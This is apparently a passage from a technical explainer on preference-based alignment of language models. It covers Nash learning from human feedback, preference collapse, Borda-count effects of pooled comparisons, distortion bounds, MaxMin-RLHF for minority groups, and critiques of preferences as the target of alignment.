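max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

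In the example, always giving A loses to C two times in three. The solution is to give each response a third of the time. Against A, this mixture wins half the time when it gives A, a third of the time when it gives B, and two-thirds of the time when it gives C, which averages to ½. The same holds against B and C.

No reward is equivalent to this objective. As in the one-state examples, any reward that makes this mixture optimal must score all three responses equally, and then always giving A is also optimal.

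Nash learning is another convex objective. The win rate against a fixed opponent is linear in the policy, so the minimum win rate over all opponents is concave. As with other convex objectives, the reward changes during training, because each response's reward is its win rate against the current opponent. In the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the game has a unique solution when each player has a KL term. Munos and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to this solution, so developers don't have to store earlier ones.

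The researchers tested Nash learning on summarising text, with a large language model as the judge. The judge preferred the best version's summaries to those of an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. They do not claim this proves Nash learning is better, because the two methods used different learned models and they had not tuned the settings extensively.

Nash learning does not always produce a mixed policy. Liu and colleagues prove that, without KL terms or ties, it settles on a single response exactly when that response beats each of the others by a majority. When only two responses are possible, one always beats the other.

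### A 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B. Nash learning always gives A. Reward maximisation does too, because A's Bradley–Terry score is higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41, and any lead is enough. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a 51/49 split would give the same result. They call it "preference collapse" when training all but ignores minority preferences.

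With a KL term, the optimal odds of A are the reference policy's odds multiplied by 1.5^(1/β).

| Reference policy (A/B) | β | Optimal policy (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 60/40 |
| 50/50 | 0.5 | 69/31 |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 98/2 |
| 90/10 | 1 | 93/7 |
| 10/90 | 1 | 14/86 |

Every row has the same annotator preferences and the same reward. The regulariser determines how the policy balances the majority against the minority, and the policy matches the annotators exactly when β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform.

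Xiao and colleagues prove that matching the reward model's preferences in general requires an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. In language models, this bonus rewards spreading probability over all possible strings, which mostly encourages gibberish. A small model trained this way had a perplexity (a measure of how unnatural the text is) above 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Limiting the bonus to meaningful responses solved this problem. In tests on two models, the resulting policies were 29% and 41% closer in KL divergence to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF.

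Matching is not always desirable. If 60% of users want A and 40% want B, always giving A satisfies 60% of them, while a 60/40 mixture satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. On a factual question that 40% of annotators get wrong, a matching model would be wrong 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues require matching only when the answer depends on opinion.

### What pooled comparisons measure

A 60/40 split between A and B can mean that 60% of people always prefer A, or that everyone slightly prefers A but chooses inconsistently. Pooled data do not distinguish the two cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for whatever affects the annotators but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the annotator is and which instructions they followed.

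They prove that when annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate against the others, called the Borda count after a voting rule. This holds because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals the observed one, and a higher score means a higher predicted win rate.

The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the top score although most annotators prefer A. One can defend B as the response that nobody ranks last. But if the developers had left C out of the data, A would have come first. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley–Terry model does not fit preferences exactly, the scores depend on how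 often each response appears in the data.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20% gain 10, including it raises average utility by 1.2 but loses 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data. The fitted scores recover it when individual differences behave like random noise with the same distribution for every response. That condition fails here because people differ far more about the grant than about other content.

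Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility this missing information can cost. In their model, each user has a personal utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses between two responses by the Bradley–Terry formula with those utilities multiplied by a constant b. The larger b is, the more reliably choices follow utilities. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by what the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

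(b/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵇ)/(1 − e⁻ᵇ).

This is 1.08 for b = 1 and 2.5 for b = 5.

For example, suppose b = 5 and about 20% of users have a utility of 1 for response A and 0 for every other response. The remaining 80% have a utility of 0 for A and 0.1 for every other response. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weaker one, so every comparison comes out about even. The data therefore don't distinguish A from the other responses, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

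Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without a limit on the KL divergence. Its policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, which limits how far its own average utility can fall below that policy's. A reward model's distortion is at most the square of the bound above without a KL limit, but can grow exponentially in b with one. Gölz and colleagues prove the exponential growth using comparisons in which the mix of responses is very different from the reference policy's, and leave open whether it can occur when the two match. These results describe worst cases and assume that one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

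### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead aims to help the group that a model serves worst. Its impossibility theorem shows that when developers train on pooled comparisons instead of a group's own reward, the group's loss is at least proportional to ε(1 − η)/β², where η is the group's share of the annotators and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. Small, unusual groups therefore have the largest guaranteed losses. But the theorem compares the pooled model with one tailored to the group. If two groups want different things, no single model can match both tailored models, whether or not it learned from a single reward.

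Their method first groups annotators by repeatedly assigning each one to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting the models. It then trains the language model on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. Max-min goals are among those that no single reward can rank correctly, so the reward changes during training here too.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced positive, short ones. In a larger test with Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups and judged the results. The table shows how often the single reward model predicted each group's choices correctly, and how often the trained model beat the original model by each group's standards.

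| Training | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| One reward, groups 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| One reward, groups 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5% | 60% |

The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the smaller group also did better under max-min training in two other pairs of groups. In the film-review experiment, one response could please both groups. When groups want incompatible things, max-min training protects a group that makes up 1% of people as much as one that makes up 99%. It also requires the groups' scores to be on a common scale. As with learned costs, comparisons do not determine the zero point of a group's scores,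 and moving it can change which group counts as worst off.

### Goals about the whole range of outputs

Suppose two annotators find A and B equally good, but the first wants the model to give each half the time and the second doesn't care about the mix. Both will choose A over B about half the time, so no learning method can tell the annotators apart from these comparisons. The fitted reward is the same for A and B, so always giving A is optimal for it, even though the first annotator wants a mix.

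The same problem affects any goal about the distribution of outputs, such as variety or political balance. Comparisons of single responses provide evidence about the corners of the polytope K, where the model always gives the same response to a prompt, but objectives that agree at every corner can disagree everywhere else. Nash learning does not help because it defines the preference between two policies as an average over pairs of single responses. In the example, every policy beats every other exactly half the time.

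If a cap on refusals is only a rough check on the model's judgement, annotators who correctly judge when the model should refuse should be enough to keep the overall rate acceptable. They are not enough if the cap is a hard limit, for instance because refused requests go to staff who can handle only 5% of all requests. A judgement about one request contains no information about how many others the staff have received.

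One remedy is to ask people to compare sets of responses. An annotator who prefers the pair (A, B) to both (A, A) and (B, B) shows a preference for variety. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, adapted two standard training methods to use such comparisons and found that this improved diversity and reduced bias more effectively than comparing single responses. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a similar idea to designing molecules. Each candidate is scored for usefulness and each group of candidates for diversity, and training compares a group's diversity score with those of other groups generated under the same conditions. As with pass@k, the diversity score is an ordinary reward for a set, but its expected value is a nonlinear function of the policy that generates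 the set's members independently.

Small sets give little information about rates. A model that refuses 5% of the time produces no refusals in 60% of sets of ten, and a model that refuses 10% of the time produces none in 35%. People could instead compare whole models, using summaries of how each behaves over thousands of prompts, but each judgement would take far more work to collect. For a stated cap, counting refusals and training with an explicit constraint is simpler. Judgements of sets are more useful for qualities such as balance, which people may recognise without being able to define.

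### The defence of scalar rewards

Many of these failures come from pooling anonymous comparisons, so a defender of scalar rewards can argue that the reward model needs better inputs. In the rock, paper, scissors example, each annotator has a consistent ranking, and a score r(x, y, u) that also depends on the user u fits all the rankings. Including u would also let the admissions chatbot tell low-income students about grants without bothering anyone else.

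Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study models that are told which groups a user belongs to. If half the users want only A and half want only B, every fixed policy has an average utility of ½, while one that adapts to the user's type can achieve 1. Groups often overlap, and learning a policy for each combination of K groups could mean solving 2ᴷ problems. Their algorithm learns one policy that achieves the bound of Gölz and colleagues for all the groups at once. The amount of data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

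In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the algorithm that conditions on the user had an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-served group, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The algorithm learns from pairwise win rates instead of a reward model, so the result is better evidence for conditioning on the user than for scalar scores.

Developers can also choose explicitly how to combine conflicting preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response, then chose a rule for turning that range into one number. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of tests with prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of their predicted range cut this to 13%,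 while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The final score is still a single number, but the developers have chosen to make it cautious when the annotators' standards conflict.

When many people have to share one output, such as an encyclopedia article, better inputs do not help, and someone has to choose how to weigh their interests. One reward can express that choice if it is a weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and the developers can measure the utilities. Ratings may help, since Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to reported utilities by least squares recovers their average.

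### Preferences as the target of alignment

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to using preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, that these values may have no common scale, and that the resulting preferences change with time and context. A theory that tells an agent to satisfy preferences also does not determine which preferences are acceptable. They would restrict learned rewards to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Elsewhere, they argue, an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as the standards for a good assistant, that the people affected have agreed on through negotiation.

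They also criticise developers for treating judgements about a specific norm as overall preferences. An annotator who picks the less harmful of two responses is applying a standard and may personally prefer the other. Pooling that choice with judgements of helpfulness, as the dataset above does, loses this distinction.

Developers would still need to turn an agreed standard into a training signal. If judges grade each response against the standard, the grades can serve as a scalar reward, so the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues changes what the reward measures without ruling out a single reward. But a role can also have standards that apply across many responses. An assistant might be expected to treat political parties evenly, for example, and judges who see one response at a time cannot grade that.
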